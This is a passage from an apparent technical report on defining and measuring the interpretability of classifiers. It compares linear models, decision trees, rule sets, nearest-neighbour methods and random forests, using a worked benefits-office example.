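f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

where β is a constant and each w is a weight. Räz names several properties that make such a model easy to grasp. Its graph is a flat surface. Each weight shows how strongly its feature counts. The contributions add up without affecting one another. Finally, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, a property that only linear models have. A person who has seen what one step does at a single point therefore knows what it does at every other point. In the city office's table, irregular hours add 1 point for every claimant.

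A decision tree that predicts a number instead divides the possible inputs into regions and gives each region a constant output. Suppose a tree predicts how much a household was overpaid last year. For monthly incomes up to £500 it predicts £40. For higher incomes it predicts £90 if the office checked the claim in the past six months, and £300 otherwise. Someone who knows the £40 can infer nothing about the other two amounts, so they have to see how the tree divides the inputs and read off the value in each region. This is easy because the answers along each path form a short description of the region. An arbitrary division into rectangles might have no such description.

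Räz then checks whether small trees and linear models share a mathematical property. Small trees are in general not linear, smooth or continuous, because their output jumps at each split. They need not be monotone either, since the output can rise and then fall as an input grows. If small trees and linear models both count as highly interpretable, none of these properties can be necessary for high interpretability. The only functions both families can express are constants, given by a tree with no splits or a linear model with zero weights. Räz concludes that there are two paradigms of interpretability, in which people grasp a linear model through the form of its function and a tree through the form of its partition.

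Linear models and decision trees both become harder to understand as they use more features. But unlike a linear model, a tree can keep growing until it fits any finite dataset perfectly, so only small trees are interpretable.

### Additive curves and hinges

Two more general kinds of model show what happens when designers relax these forms. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each constant weight with a curve:

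f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

The effect of age on a medical risk might fall until 30, stay level until 60 and then rise steeply. An extra year no longer has the same effect at every age, so a person cannot infer the whole curve from one point. But the effect of age still does not depend on the other features, so an analyst can plot each feature's curve separately and read the model one chart at a time.

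Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) use hinge functions. The hinge (X − t)₊ is 0 while X is below t and equals X − t above it. Its mirror image, (t − X)₊, is positive below t and 0 above. MARS multiplies some hinges together, gives each product a weight and adds up the results. An office that recorded amounts instead of yes/no answers might obtain the term

0.001 × (income change − 200)₊ × (12 − months since last check)₊

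For an income change of £500 and a check two months ago, this term adds 0.001 × 300 × 10 = 3 points. It adds nothing if the change is below £200 or the last check was over a year ago. The training procedure starts from a constant, repeatedly adds the pair of terms that reduces the error most, and then removes the terms that contribute least. An analyst can then sort the terms by number of features to see which features act alone and which act together, and can plot the terms with one or two features.

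MARS seems to unite the two paradigms, because each hinge splits a feature's range as a tree does, while the terms add up as in a linear model. Räz considers this union weak. The criterion for how many terms to keep penalises both the number of variables and the number of splits, but no theory determines how to weigh one against the other, so the designer still has to choose between a more linear model and a more tree-like one.

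Räz identifies four things in these cases that reduce interpretability: more input features, a larger model, more complicated curves for single features, and interactions among more features. These don't combine into a single degree of interpretability. For example, GAMs allow complicated curves but no interactions, whereas MARS allows interactions but only simple curves. A small tree may let four features interact and still be easy to follow, because the interaction is a sequence of yes/no questions.

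Small linear models and small trees arguably have short descriptions in common, but the length of a description depends on the language used to write it. For classifiers, one can calculate how much the length changes from one language to another.

### The same classifier as a sum, as rules and as a tree

Räz discusses models that output numbers and leaves classification for further work. Classification changes the picture somewhat. In the city office's table, irregular hours always add 1 to the score, but they change the class only if the other features give exactly 3 points. That happens only when the claimant's income has changed and neither of the other two features applies. The points table hides this fact, and an equivalent tree makes it obvious:

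- If income changed recently, ask about a missing document, then an earlier correction, then irregular hours. The first "yes" sends the claim to review, and three times "no" lets it pass.
- If income did not change, review the claim only if a document is missing and the office has corrected an earlier claim.

The question about hours appears on only one path of the tree. The tree does not show that a missing document and an earlier correction count equally.

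Linear and rule-like models overlap more when they are classifiers than when they output numbers. "Review if income changed" is both a linear classifier with one weight and a decision tree with one question, and any linear classifier over yes/no features has an equivalent tree. The two forms differ in which classifiers they can express briefly, or at all.

The four rules for review given earlier (A and B, A and C, A and D, or B and C) are all minimal, because dropping a condition from any of them would send to review some claim that passes under the score. According to *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017), a classifier in which a "yes" can only count towards one class has exactly one set of minimal rules, so no other set of rules in this format would be shorter. Passing takes three rules: neither A nor B, neither A nor C, or none of B, C and D. Each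 leaf of a tree corresponds to one rule, so a tree needs at least as many leaves as the minimum numbers of rules for the two classes added together, which is one of the size comparisons in *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas* (2020). For the office, the minimum is 4 + 3 = 7 leaves, and the tree above has seven.

**At least six of eleven.** Suppose the office adopts a checklist of eleven warning signs and reviews any claim with at least six of them. As a sum, this is one point per sign and a threshold of 6. As rules, it requires a separate rule for every group of six signs, and there are

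11! ÷ (6! × 5!) = 462

such groups. None of the rules is superfluous, because a claim with exactly six signs satisfies only the rule that names those six. No rule can be shorter either, because a rule with five conditions would flag some claims with only five signs. Passing also takes 462 rules, one for each group of six absent signs, so the smallest tree has 924 leaves, although no claim has to answer more than eleven questions.

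Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues (2023) give a smaller example in *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas*. They trained a tree on data that followed the rule "at least three of five", and the resulting tree had 19 questions and 20 leaves. They propose allowing "at least k of" as an operator inside rules, since doctors already use checklists of symptoms. The rule then fits on one line. The operator also shortens the city office's score to "review if at least two of A, B and C hold, or if A and D hold".

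Some conditions can be written as short rules but not as a weighted sum with a threshold. Suppose two registers record whether a claimant has a partner, and the office wants to review a claim when exactly one of them lists a partner. Two rules are enough: the first register lists a partner but the second does not, or the second does but the first does not. To try the same with a sum, let the registers have weights p and q, and review a claim when its total is at least t. A claim with no partner in either register must pass, so t must be greater than 0. A claim with a partner in only one register must be reviewed, so p and q must each be at least t, and p + q must be at least 2t. But a claim with a partner in both must pass, so p + q must also be less than t, which contradicts the previous condition when t is positive. Using curves instead of weights would not help, because a curve over a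 yes/no feature has only two values and the same contradiction follows.

| Classifier | As a sum | Rules for review | Leaves in the smallest tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| City office's score | 4 weights | 4 | 7 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 5 equal weights | 10 | 20 |
| At least 6 of 11 | 11 equal weights | 462 | 924 |
| Exactly one of 2 | Impossible | 2 | 4 |

Most classifiers have no linear form. For example, four yes/no features give sixteen possible claims, and there are 65,536 ways to sort those claims into two classes. A weighted sum of the features with a threshold can express only 1,882 of them.

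Some rule lists can be written as weighted sums, but the sums are awkward. In a list of ten single-condition rules tried in order, the first rule that applies must override all later ones. The obvious way to achieve this in a sum is to double the weight at each step from the last rule to the first, with a positive sign for one class and a negative sign for the other. The last rule then gets 1 point and the first gets 512, so few people would want to do the sum by hand, although the list is easy to follow.

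*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011), which compares many ways of writing logical formulas, uses a test called succinctness. One form is at least as succinct as another if it can restate everything in the other form without the length growing faster than some fixed power of the original length. Neither sums nor rule sets meet this standard relative to the other, because sums cannot express the register check and the rules for a majority of signs roughly double in number with each added sign. A classifier can therefore be short in one form and very long or impossible to write in the other, so having a short description is not the common property that Räz failed to find.

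The set of rules is so long because it must reproduce the majority vote exactly. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) shows that a much smaller set can agree with the vote on all but a small share of possible inputs. The number of rules then grows exponentially with the square root of the number of features, rather than with the number of features. For benefit claims, however, the inputs on which the rules and the vote disagree may make up a large share of actual claims.

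### Does reasoning from similar cases belong?

A classifier can also compare a new case with stored ones. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, treat this as one of three families of interpretable models, alongside additive and rule-based models. In their example, a classifier uses lung capacity and exhaled carbon monoxide to decide whether a patient has Covid-19. It finds the five most similar patients on record and, because four of them did not have the disease, classifies the new patient as negative. Rudin and colleagues also list case-based reasoning among interpretable methods.

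A doctor can look at five earlier patients and judge whether the comparison makes sense. Predicting how the classifier will classify other patients is harder, because that depends on every stored case and on how it measures distance. Guidotti and colleagues therefore measure the complexity of one decision by the number of retrieved cases and the complexity of the whole model by the size of its memory.

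With yes/no features and ordinary distance, the comparison turns out to be additive. The squared distance between a claim x and a stored case a is

d² = (a₁² + … + aₙ²) + (1 − 2a₁)x₁ + … + (1 − 2aₙ)xₙ

because a feature that is 0 or 1 equals its own square. To ask which of two stored cases is closer is therefore to compare two weighted sums. Hajnal, Liu and Turán (2020), in *Nearest neighbor representations of Boolean functions*, prove that every linear classifier over yes/no features is equivalent to a choice between just two reference points.

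For the city office, one of these points can be the claim with no "yes" answers, (0, 0, 0, 0), and the other is about (1.17, 0.78, 0.78, 0.39). The claim with an income change and irregular hours has a squared distance of 2 from the first point and 1.61 from the second, so it goes to review. The claim with a missing document and irregular hours has squared distances of 2 and 2.39, so it passes. The two points reproduce the score exactly, but the second can't be a real claim, because each answer is coded as 0 or 1. Kilic, Sima and Bruck (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Representations of Neurons*, study how precisely such points must be specified and report that the known two-point construction may need more than n binary digits per coordinate for n features.

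Explanations by similar cases appeal to people because the cases are real, but requiring real cases can increase the number that must be stored. The rule "at least six of eleven signs" still needs only two: a claim with all eleven signs and a claim with none. For "at least three of eleven", the counting argument in Hajnal and colleagues' paper shows that the office would have to store at least nine. If the class depended on whether the number of signs was odd or even, the office would have to store all 2,048 possible claims, although twelve points would be enough if they could be fictitious.

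Stored cases have one advantage over rules. *Counting and Covering in Nearest-Neighbour Representations of Boolean Functions* (2026) shows that swapping the two classes doesn't change the minimum number of stored cases. The number of rules can change, as with the office's score, which needs four rules for review but three for passing.

When a classifier stores few cases and its distance is a count of matching features or another short sum, a person can follow it by adding up the terms and using an if-then rule to choose the nearest case. Such a classifier meets the definition used here without a third form of reasoning. Guidotti and colleagues could object that reasoning by analogy is a separate mental process and that people compare cases without adding anything up. This is plausible, particularly for images, but seeing that two photographs look alike does not tell a person why the classifier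 measured a small distance between them. Whether people's judgments of similarity agree with the classifier's distances depends on the audience, so researchers have to test it on people.

### Why "expressible as rules" excludes nothing

Any classifier with finitely many possible inputs can be written as rules by listing every input with its class, as the outsider did earlier with the city office's sixteen claims. Computers store even photographs in a finite number of digits, so in principle such a list exists for every image classifier. If a definition required only that a classifier could be expressed as rules, every classifier would therefore count as interpretable.

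Combining sums with rules makes the problem worse. Many neural networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum and replace it with 0 if it is negative. This operation, called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), is the same function as the hinge in MARS. Each unit is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. For all inputs that produce the same on-off pattern, the whole network is a linear model. The network is thus a set of if-then rules, each of which applies a linear model. Fifty units could in principle form 2⁵⁰ patterns, about a thousand trillion, although many may never occur.

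A tiny network can still be easy to follow. With X and Y for the two registers, the formula

ReLU(X + Y) − 2 × ReLU(X + Y − 1)

gives 1 when exactly one register lists a partner and 0 otherwise. Anyone can check this by trying the four cases. As Lipton argued, the type of a model does not by itself settle whether people can follow it.

A definition needs a limit on model size, which can be measured from the model itself in several ways. But the limit is easy to evade if any feature is allowed. For example, the office could define a feature Z as "the black box flags this claim" and adopt the single rule "if Z, review". Guidotti and colleagues therefore also require that people can understand the features. Transformed features must either be understandable in themselves or come with an intelligible explanation of how they are derived from the original inputs.

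A definition of rule-like reasoning must also limit the calculations permitted in each step, because otherwise a single condition can contain an entire black-box model. In Guidotti and colleagues' formal scheme, the condition in a rule may be as simple as "age over 65", but it may also be a weighted sum compared with a threshold, such as 0.3 × age + 0.7 × blood pressure, or a measure of similarity to a reference case in a transformed space.

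The office could, for instance, require at most twelve recorded yes/no features, combined either by whole-number points or by at most ten rules with up to three conditions each. The benefits score meets this requirement in both forms, the checklist of eleven signs only as a sum, and the register check only as rules. These limits do not follow from mathematics, and Räz doubts that anyone could justify a single cut-off, because there is no single degree to which it would apply. A regulator or an office can still set limits for a particular use and explain them, as it does with other standards.

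### Borderline cases

Scoring systems are linear models, so they belong to the additive form, but some look like rules. In *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, Ustun and Rudin (2014) trained two small classifiers to separate benign from malignant breast tumours. A scoring system multiplied one measurement by 4 and another by 2, and compared the total with 17. It misclassified 3.4% of cases held back from training. A "rule table" checked whether at least five of eight measurements were 3 or higher, and misclassified 4.8%. The difference is within the variation between test rounds. Ustun and Rudin recommend rule tables because the user does not have to compute a mathematical expression. But their method treats the table as a linear model whose weights are all 0 or 1, and writing it as ordinary rules would take 56 lines. The reasoning is additive because the user has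 to count how many measurements are 3 or higher.

Thresholds on measurements similarly make the distinction between linear models and GAMs less clear. In the sleep apnea score described earlier, each condition on the body mass index has a constant weight, but the points are a step function of the index itself, with steps at 30 and 40. Guidotti and colleagues note that credit scorecards have the same structure.

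**Pairwise interactions.** Some additive models include terms that depend on two features at once. One such term solves the register problem, since X + Y − 2XY is 1 only when exactly one register lists a partner. The reasoning is still additive, but a person now adds the effects of pairs to those of single features. A coloured grid can show the effect of any one pair, but there can be many pairs to read, since thirty features form 435. If a designer may use interactions of any size, a sum can express every classifier over yes/no features, with up to one term for each combination of features. Limiting the size of interactions therefore restricts what a sum can express, as limiting the number of leaves does for a tree. Two features per interaction is a convenient maximum because charts can still display the effects.

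**Random forests.** A random forest trains many decision trees on different parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Each tree is rule-like and the vote is a simple sum, but the combination can be hard to follow. In *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) show that the path a case follows in a single tree gives a reason for its class, whereas in a forest the reason has to combine the paths of all the trees that voted for the winning class and may contain many irrelevant conditions. Their example uses three small trees to recognise a genus of orchid from four yes/no features. For a flower with all four features, the combined paths mention all four, although two of them (fragrant flowers and a particular pattern of growth) are enough to determine the class.

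Audemard and colleagues also prove that a set of rules can be quickly converted into an equivalent forest, while the reverse conversion can produce a set of rules that grows faster than any fixed power of the forest's size. In the checklist example, a forest of eleven trees that each check for one sign, combined by majority vote, flags a claim for review exactly when it has at least six signs. Expressing this forest as rules takes 462 of them, but it is also a simple sum that anyone can follow. A forest in which each tree uses only one feature is an additive model and may be interpretable. When a forest has hundreds of trees that each use several features, a person cannot separate the features' contributions or reduce the vote to a short list of rules.

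Programs can still convert particular random forests into exactly equivalent decision graphs, which are like trees except that different paths can merge. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) compares methods for doing this. On its benchmark datasets, one earlier method was on average 13 times as fast as another but produced graphs about three times as large. Software can search such a graph for the reasons behind a decision, but a person can follow it only if it is small.

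**Linear models on transformed features.** Suppose the office replaces the two register entries with one feature, "the registers disagree". A linear model with a single weight can now express the rule that no linear model could express using the original entries. This is acceptable because the new feature has a plain meaning and anyone can compute it from the two entries. But the registers are now compared when the feature is computed, before the linear model is applied, so an assessment has to state where the model begins, as with the code K17.

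An inspector can retrace some heavier transformations more fully than others. To check a lender's ratio of debt to income, an inspector only has to divide one recorded number by another. A neural network may need millions of operations to compute an embedding of an applicant's letter, too many to repeat by hand. Guidotti and colleagues assume that designers can always supply a set of features made up of understandable concepts. That is reasonable for income and missing documents, but for text and images it depends on whether networks can be made to produce readable concepts and whether the names of those concepts are accurate.

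## How can the degree of interpretability be measured from the model itself?

The simplest way to measure a model's interpretability without testing it on people is to count its parts. But the same classifier can take several forms, and each has different parts to count.

### Counts within one family

For a linear model, the usual measure is the number of non-zero weights:

size = I(w₁ ≠ 0) + I(w₂ ≠ 0) + … + I(wₙ ≠ 0)

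Here I(…) equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Guidotti and colleagues use this count, although their printed formula subtracts the sum from n, which counts the zero weights instead. They also consider the magnitude of the weights, for example by adding up their absolute values. For the city office's weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1, that sum is 8. The weights of 6, 4, 4 and 2 mentioned earlier give the same results and the same count of four, but they add up to 16. Magnitudes are therefore comparable only if the designer fixes the scale.

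For a set of rules, one can count the rules and the conditions in each. For a tree, one can count the leaves or the nodes (questions and leaves together), or measure the depth, which is the longest chain of questions from the start to a leaf. As with stored cases, the complexity of the whole model can differ a good deal from that of a single decision.

| City office's classifier written as | Whole model | One decision |
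|---|---|---|
| Points table | 4 weights | One weight for each "yes" |
| Rules for review | 4 rules, 8 conditions | 2 conditions in the rule that applies |
| Tree | 6 questions, 7 leaves, depth 4 | 2 to 4 questions, 2.625 on average |

The average for the tree treats all sixteen possible claims as equally common. Eight of them reach a leaf after two questions, six after three and two after four, so the average is (8×2 + 6×3 + 2×4) ÷ 16 = 2.625. The figure for the rules holds only for claims that go to review. When a claim passes, a clerk has to confirm that none of the four rules applies.

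Different complexity measures can rank the same two trees differently. A list of ten single-condition rules, in which the first "yes" decides the class, forms a tree with 11 leaves and a depth of 10. A tree that determines whether the number of "yes" answers to three questions is odd or even has 8 leaves and a depth of 3. The list is more complex by both leaf count and depth, but it classifies half of all possible inputs at the first question and another quarter at the second. It therefore needs about 2 questions on average, while the odd-or-even tree always needs 3.

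Counts also give every rule equal weight, however often it applies. Gauriat, Pencolé and colleagues (2024), in *On a Method to Measure Supervised Multiclass Model's Interpretability*, let the decision-maker set two limits for each rule. The rule must correctly cover at least a share τ of the cases in its class, and at most a share ε of the cases it covers may belong to another class. Their example, a tree that judges the wear of machine-tool spindles from their vibrations, has seven leaves and a depth of four, like the city office's tree. One leaf covers 18 of the 1,560 recordings from worn-out spindles, or 1.2%, so a minimum coverage of 5% would exclude its rule.

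Gauriat and colleagues argue that a rule with low coverage may reflect a chance pattern in the training data. That is a good reason to distrust the rule, but low coverage doesn't make a rule harder to follow. Coverage measures how much evidence supports a rule, not how interpretable the rule is as defined here.

### One count for every family

Comparing the number of weights in a linear model with the number of leaves in a decision tree, such as four weights with seven leaves, does not show which model is more interpretable. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022) explain that such counts only work within one class of models, because trees, unlike linear models, can keep growing. They propose a common measure, decision complexity, which is the minimum number of parameters a trained classifier needs to make a prediction on a new case.

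| Model | What Jo and colleagues count |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | All nodes, both questions and leaves |
| Random forest | All nodes in all trees |
| Linear model | Features in the data, plus a possible constant |
| Nearest neighbours | Stored training cases |
| Neural network | Connections between units |

The city office's points table has a decision complexity of 4, or 5 with the threshold, and its tree has a complexity of 13. If the office compared each claim with 10,000 stored ones, the figure would be 10,000. The ranking seems reasonable, but the definition and the examples don't quite match. A single claim passes through at most four questions and one leaf of the tree, so the definition, read literally, would give the tree a complexity of at most 5, the same as the points table with its threshold. For linear models, the examples count every feature in the data, so a model with four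 non-zero weights and 96 zeros would score 100, although it uses only four features to make a prediction.

A common unit also treats all parameters as equally hard to follow. The small neural network described earlier, which checks whether exactly one of two registers lists a partner, has six connections. The equivalent tree has seven nodes (three questions and four leaves). The network therefore scores as slightly more interpretable than the tree on decision complexity, though few people would agree.

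Jo and colleagues used the measure to estimate how much accuracy a classifier loses by being interpretable. They trained decision trees under limits on how differently the classifier may treat groups of people, and compared them with more complex models under the same limits. The best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate on new cases.

One could instead give harder parts more weight. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst, 2025) does this for formulas that a program finds by searching through possible expressions. A feature, constant, addition or multiplication has a weight of 1, a division or square 2, a sine or cosine 3, and an exponential, logarithm or square root 4. The complexity of the formula is the sum of these weights.

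The city office's score, 3×A + 2×B + 2×C + D, has a complexity of 13, from four features, three constants, three multiplications and three additions. Written as 3×A + 2×(B + C) + D, it has a complexity of only 11, so a tidier formula can lower the measured complexity without changing the function. The values assigned to features, constants and operations are conventions. On this scale the exponential of A has a complexity of 5, the same as A + B + C, though a benefits clerk would probably find the sum much easier.

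### Departures from additive reasoning

Counting parts requires a view of the parts. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, measure the function that a model computes instead, so their method works for any model, even one that people can only query. They split the output into an average, a separate effect for each feature, and whatever is left over:

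f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + interactions

To find a feature's effect, a program changes the feature's value in small steps, averages the resulting change in the output over suitable cases at each step, and adds up these averages. For a yes/no feature, the effect is the average change in the output when "no" becomes "yes". Three measures follow from this split.

To estimate the **number of features** a model uses, the program draws some cases from the data, changes one feature's value in each, and counts the feature as used if any output changes. In a test on housing data with trees that used one to four features, this estimate was wrong by an average of 0.28 features with 10 cases per feature, 0.02 with 50, and zero with 500. Small samples can miss features that rarely affect the output. In the city office's classifier, flipping the irregular-hours feature changes the class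 of only two of the sixteen possible claims. An outsider who flips it in ten random claims has a (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 26% chance of seeing no change and wrongly concluding that the office ignores working hours.

**Interaction strength.** This measure compares the full model with its additive part, f_add, which is the average plus the separate effects:

IAS = Σ (f(x) − f_add(x))² ÷ Σ (f(x) − f₀)²

Interaction strength is 0 if the model is purely additive, and it grows as interactions between features account for more of the variation in the output.

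Molnar and colleagues measure **main-effect complexity** by approximating each feature's curve with just enough straight segments to account for at least 95% of its variation, then counting the parameters this takes. A straight line needs one parameter. They then average the counts over the features, giving more weight to those with larger effects.

For the city office, interaction strength depends on whether one examines the score or the class. The score is a sum, so its interaction strength is 0. If we code the class as 1 for review and 0 for passing, and treat all sixteen claims as equally common, a change of income raises the share of claims that go to review from 2 in 8 to 7 in 8, an effect of 5/8. A missing document and an earlier correction have effects of 3/8 each, and irregular hours have an effect of 1/8. An additive model with these four effects accounts for 44/63 of the variation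 in the class. The remaining 19/63, or about 0.30, is the interaction strength. Molnar and colleagues apply their measures to numerical outputs such as scores, but an outsider who sees only the office's decisions would have to work with the class.

*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts interacting pairs of features instead of measuring how strongly they interact. Two features interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. For the office's class, all six pairs interact, although the interactions are fairly weak overall. The paper also counts non-monotone features, which are those where an increase raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others. The office's classifier has none, so a claimant can be sure that a "yes" never helps a claim to pass.

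Molnar and colleagues designed their measures to indicate how reliable charts of a feature's average effect are. Low values mean the charts are more reliable, because strong interactions make an average effect a poor guide to individual cases. They acknowledge that the measures ignore a model's structure and that short trees can score badly. In one of their tests, a tree of depth two predicted a property of abalone (a shellfish) from a single feature. Its main-effect complexity was 3.0, compared with 1.7 for a random forest that used all eight features. The tree scored higher because its output jumps at each split and each jump adds a parameter, even though the tree is much easier to follow than the forest.

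### A tree that imitates the model

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, measure distance from rule-like reasoning instead. They run a neural network on a set of reference cases and train a decision tree to reproduce the network's outputs. Then they count how many nodes each case passes through in the tree and take the average:

average path length = (1/N) × Σ (path length of case i)

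They chose this average over the total number of nodes because a large tree may still have short paths for most cases and long ones only for a few outliers. The measure therefore depends on how common each kind of case is. The city office's tree averages 2.625 questions if all sixteen claims are equally common. But if nine claims in ten involved neither a change of income nor a missing document, the average would be at most 0.9×2 + 0.1×4 = 2.2.

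Wu and colleagues also add the measure to the network's loss as a penalty during training. Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how the loss changes with it, which doesn't work for path length because it jumps as the tree changes shape. They therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. The method took less than twice as long as training with a standard penalty. In an artificial task, networks trained this way ranked cases about as well as networks trained with standard penalties, but the trees that imitated them had an average path length of 10, compared with more than 25 for the standard networks.

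On medical and speech data, the imitating trees agreed with the networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. Agreement was lowest, at 81%, for deaths in hospital among patients with sepsis. A doctor who finds an odd branch in such a tree cannot tell from the tree alone whether the network behaves the same way.

A short path therefore means little unless the tree also imitates the model well. For the city office, a tree with the single question "did income change?" has an average path length of 1 and agrees with the score on 13 of the 16 possible claims (also 81%). However, the tree does not show that two of the other features can send a claim to review when income has not changed. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), a follow-up to Wu and colleagues' work, keeps the tree's accuracy setting fixed so that the tree must model the network well.

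### Measures that rank classifiers differently

The city office's score, the checklist of eleven signs and the check of two registers show how much the measured degree of interpretability depends on the choice of measure. The averages and interaction strengths below are again calculated as if all possible inputs were equally common.

| Measure | City office's score | At least six of eleven signs | Exactly one of two registers |
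|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 4 | 11 | No linear form |
| Rules for review | 4 | 462 | 2 |
| Conditions in those rules | 8 | 2,772 | 4 |
| Leaves in the smallest tree | 7 | 924 | 4 |
| Average questions in that tree | 2.6 | 9.3 | 2 |
| Interaction strength of the class | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Non-monotone features | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The register check is the simplest of the three by number of rules, conditions and leaves, and the checklist is by far the most complex. But the register check is the most complex by interaction strength, with the highest possible value for these inputs. Neither register has any effect on average, because a "yes" in one sends the claim to review if the other is "no" and lets it pass if the other is also "yes". The additive part of the model is therefore a constant, and all the variation in its output comes from the interaction between the two registers.

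Both rankings are correct. Interaction strength measures how poorly additive reasoning describes the register check, and the rule count measures how poorly rule-like reasoning describes the checklist. Since interpretability as defined here allows either kind of reasoning, a poor result on one measure does not by itself show that a classifier is hard to interpret. An assessor should look for the shortest description of the classifier in either form.

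The size of the gap also depends on the measure. The checklist is 132 times as complex as the office's score by number of leaves, but only about three and a half times as complex by average number of questions. The number of leaves would matter to an auditor who has to read the whole tree, and the average number of questions to a clerk who processes one claim at a time.

### Definitions that include an observer

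None of these measures refers to the person who is supposed to follow the model. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability as a relation between two systems that process information. One is the observer, A, and the other is the model, B. If only the outputs are visible, then B is δ-interpretable by A for an input x when

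dist(f_A(x), f_B(x)) < δ

where dist measures how far apart the two outputs are. If the intermediate steps are visible too, the observer must have a sequence of results in which every step is within δ of the corresponding step in the model. The observer may have extra steps that match nothing, so the relation is not symmetric. The degree of interpretability, u, is the share of inputs for which the condition holds.

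Suppose a clerk at the city office skips the arithmetic and guesses "review" whenever income has changed. The guess matches the classifier for 13 of the 16 claims, so u = 0.81 if only outputs are compared. If the steps are compared too, u = 0, because this clerk has no running totals. A second clerk adds up the points in the same order as the computer. For the claim with a change of income and irregular hours, the clerk and the computer both get running totals of 3, 3, 3 and 4. Their totals also match for every other claim, so u = 1 even when the steps are compared.

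The version that uses only outputs gives odd results if f_A is the observer's own judgment. It would rate a black box as fully interpretable to a doctor who reaches the same diagnosis in every case, even if the two rely on entirely different signs. A doctor who knows exactly why a simple model gets certain cases wrong would disagree with it on those cases, which would lower the model's interpretability score. Both problems shrink if f_A is instead the observer's prediction of the model's output, which tests of simulatability measure.

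Pan and Zhang explain that nobody can write down a human being as system A, because people may recognise things through infinitely many processes and no known formula describes them. For example, a person may recognise a handwritten 4 as two strokes that cross, as one stroke next to a plus sign, or at a glance, without dividing it into parts. To apply the formal definition in practice, they therefore show users what each unit in a network responds to and ask them to answer yes or no to whether it corresponds to a meaningful concept. They keep the units that users accept, retrain the rest and ask again.

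In January 2026, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, proposed to define interpretability through symmetries, which are properties that stay the same under some transformation. They hypothesise that four are enough. The first, inference equivariance, requires that a user's inference match the model's. There are two routes from an input to a conclusion in the user's own terms:

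1. The model classifies the input, and someone translates the class into the user's terms.
2. Someone translates the input into the user's terms, and the user works out the class.

The model satisfies inference equivariance if both routes lead to the same conclusion for every input. For the city office, one route goes from the coded claim to the output "1" and then to "an inspector will look at this file". On the other, the claimant starts from "my pay changed and I work irregular hours" and must reach the same conclusion.

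For the office's classifier, anyone can check this with sixteen comparisons, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, too many for anyone to check. (Barbiero and colleagues greatly overstate this number as more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.) The user might also predict every output correctly without knowing how the model arrives at it. The other three symmetries are meant to deal with these problems.

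**Information invariance** requires that the model keep only the information needed for the task. In the office's score, a missing document and an earlier correction count equally, so only the number of them that apply matters. That leaves 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations to check instead of 16, with no loss of accuracy. The reduction can be far greater for large models.

**Concept-closure invariance** requires that the model's terms and the user's terms refer to the same things. Translating "black" into French as "un" instead of "noir" changes the meaning. Similarly, a feature called "income changed recently" fails this requirement if the computer sets it to "yes" for a claimant whose pay has never changed.

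**Structural invariance** requires the model to have a form the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a student who can think only in linear terms and a researcher who can also think in quadratic ones. A quadratic model is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

A model counts as interpretable for a given user if it satisfies all four symmetries, so the definition gives a yes or no rather than a degree. Barbiero and colleagues discuss the objection that no universal mathematical definition can exist because interpretability depends on the user and the task. They reply that three of the symmetries refer explicitly to a person, so one definition can give different results for different people. This reply is good but incomplete, because the definition takes the set of models that a user can reason about as given. Under the definition, whether five features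 are easier for a claimant than fifty depends on which models someone has put into that set, and finding out which ones belong there requires experiments on people. The proposal therefore combines interpretability with understandability, as this report uses those terms.

They also concede that properties such as simplicity have no agreed formal definition yet, so it is hard to establish whether four symmetries cover them all. They answer that researchers can add or refine symmetries later.

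### A benchmark that compares like with like

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran what they describe as the most extensive comparison of interpretable methods so far. They tested nine methods for predicting numbers and seven for classification on 216 real datasets, 79 of which were two-class classification problems, in more than 700,000 training runs. They did not rank the methods by interpretability. They argue that each type of model has its own kind of complexity, so no count can be used to compare, for example, a method that looks up similar cases with one that produces a formula. Researchers could in principle compare them by testing people, but Billa and colleagues consider such tests subjective and nearly impossible to standardise across types of model.

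They therefore compare interpretability only within families. For linear models they count the weights whose absolute value is at least 0.000001, and for trees they count the nodes. For classification, this allows a direct comparison of ordinary decision trees with GOSDT, a method that searches for the best small tree. GOSDT's trees were much smaller, but they were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train. The extra time would be easily manageable for an office that retrains its classifier once a year, but it would matter in a system that retrains every few minutes.

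Accuracy gave little reason to prefer one model family over another in classification. Explainable boosting machines, additive models with a curve for each feature and sometimes for pairs of features, were slightly ahead. Naive Bayes, a simple method based on probabilities, did badly on most datasets. The results of the others overlapped too much to give a stable ranking, and properties such as the number of features or class balance did not predict which method would be most accurate. On a single dataset, the best and worst methods could still differ considerably. An office that wants an interpretable classifier would therefore do better to try several forms on its own data than to rely on a general ranking. The benchmark included no black boxes, so it cannot show how much accuracy would be lost by choosing one of these forms instead.

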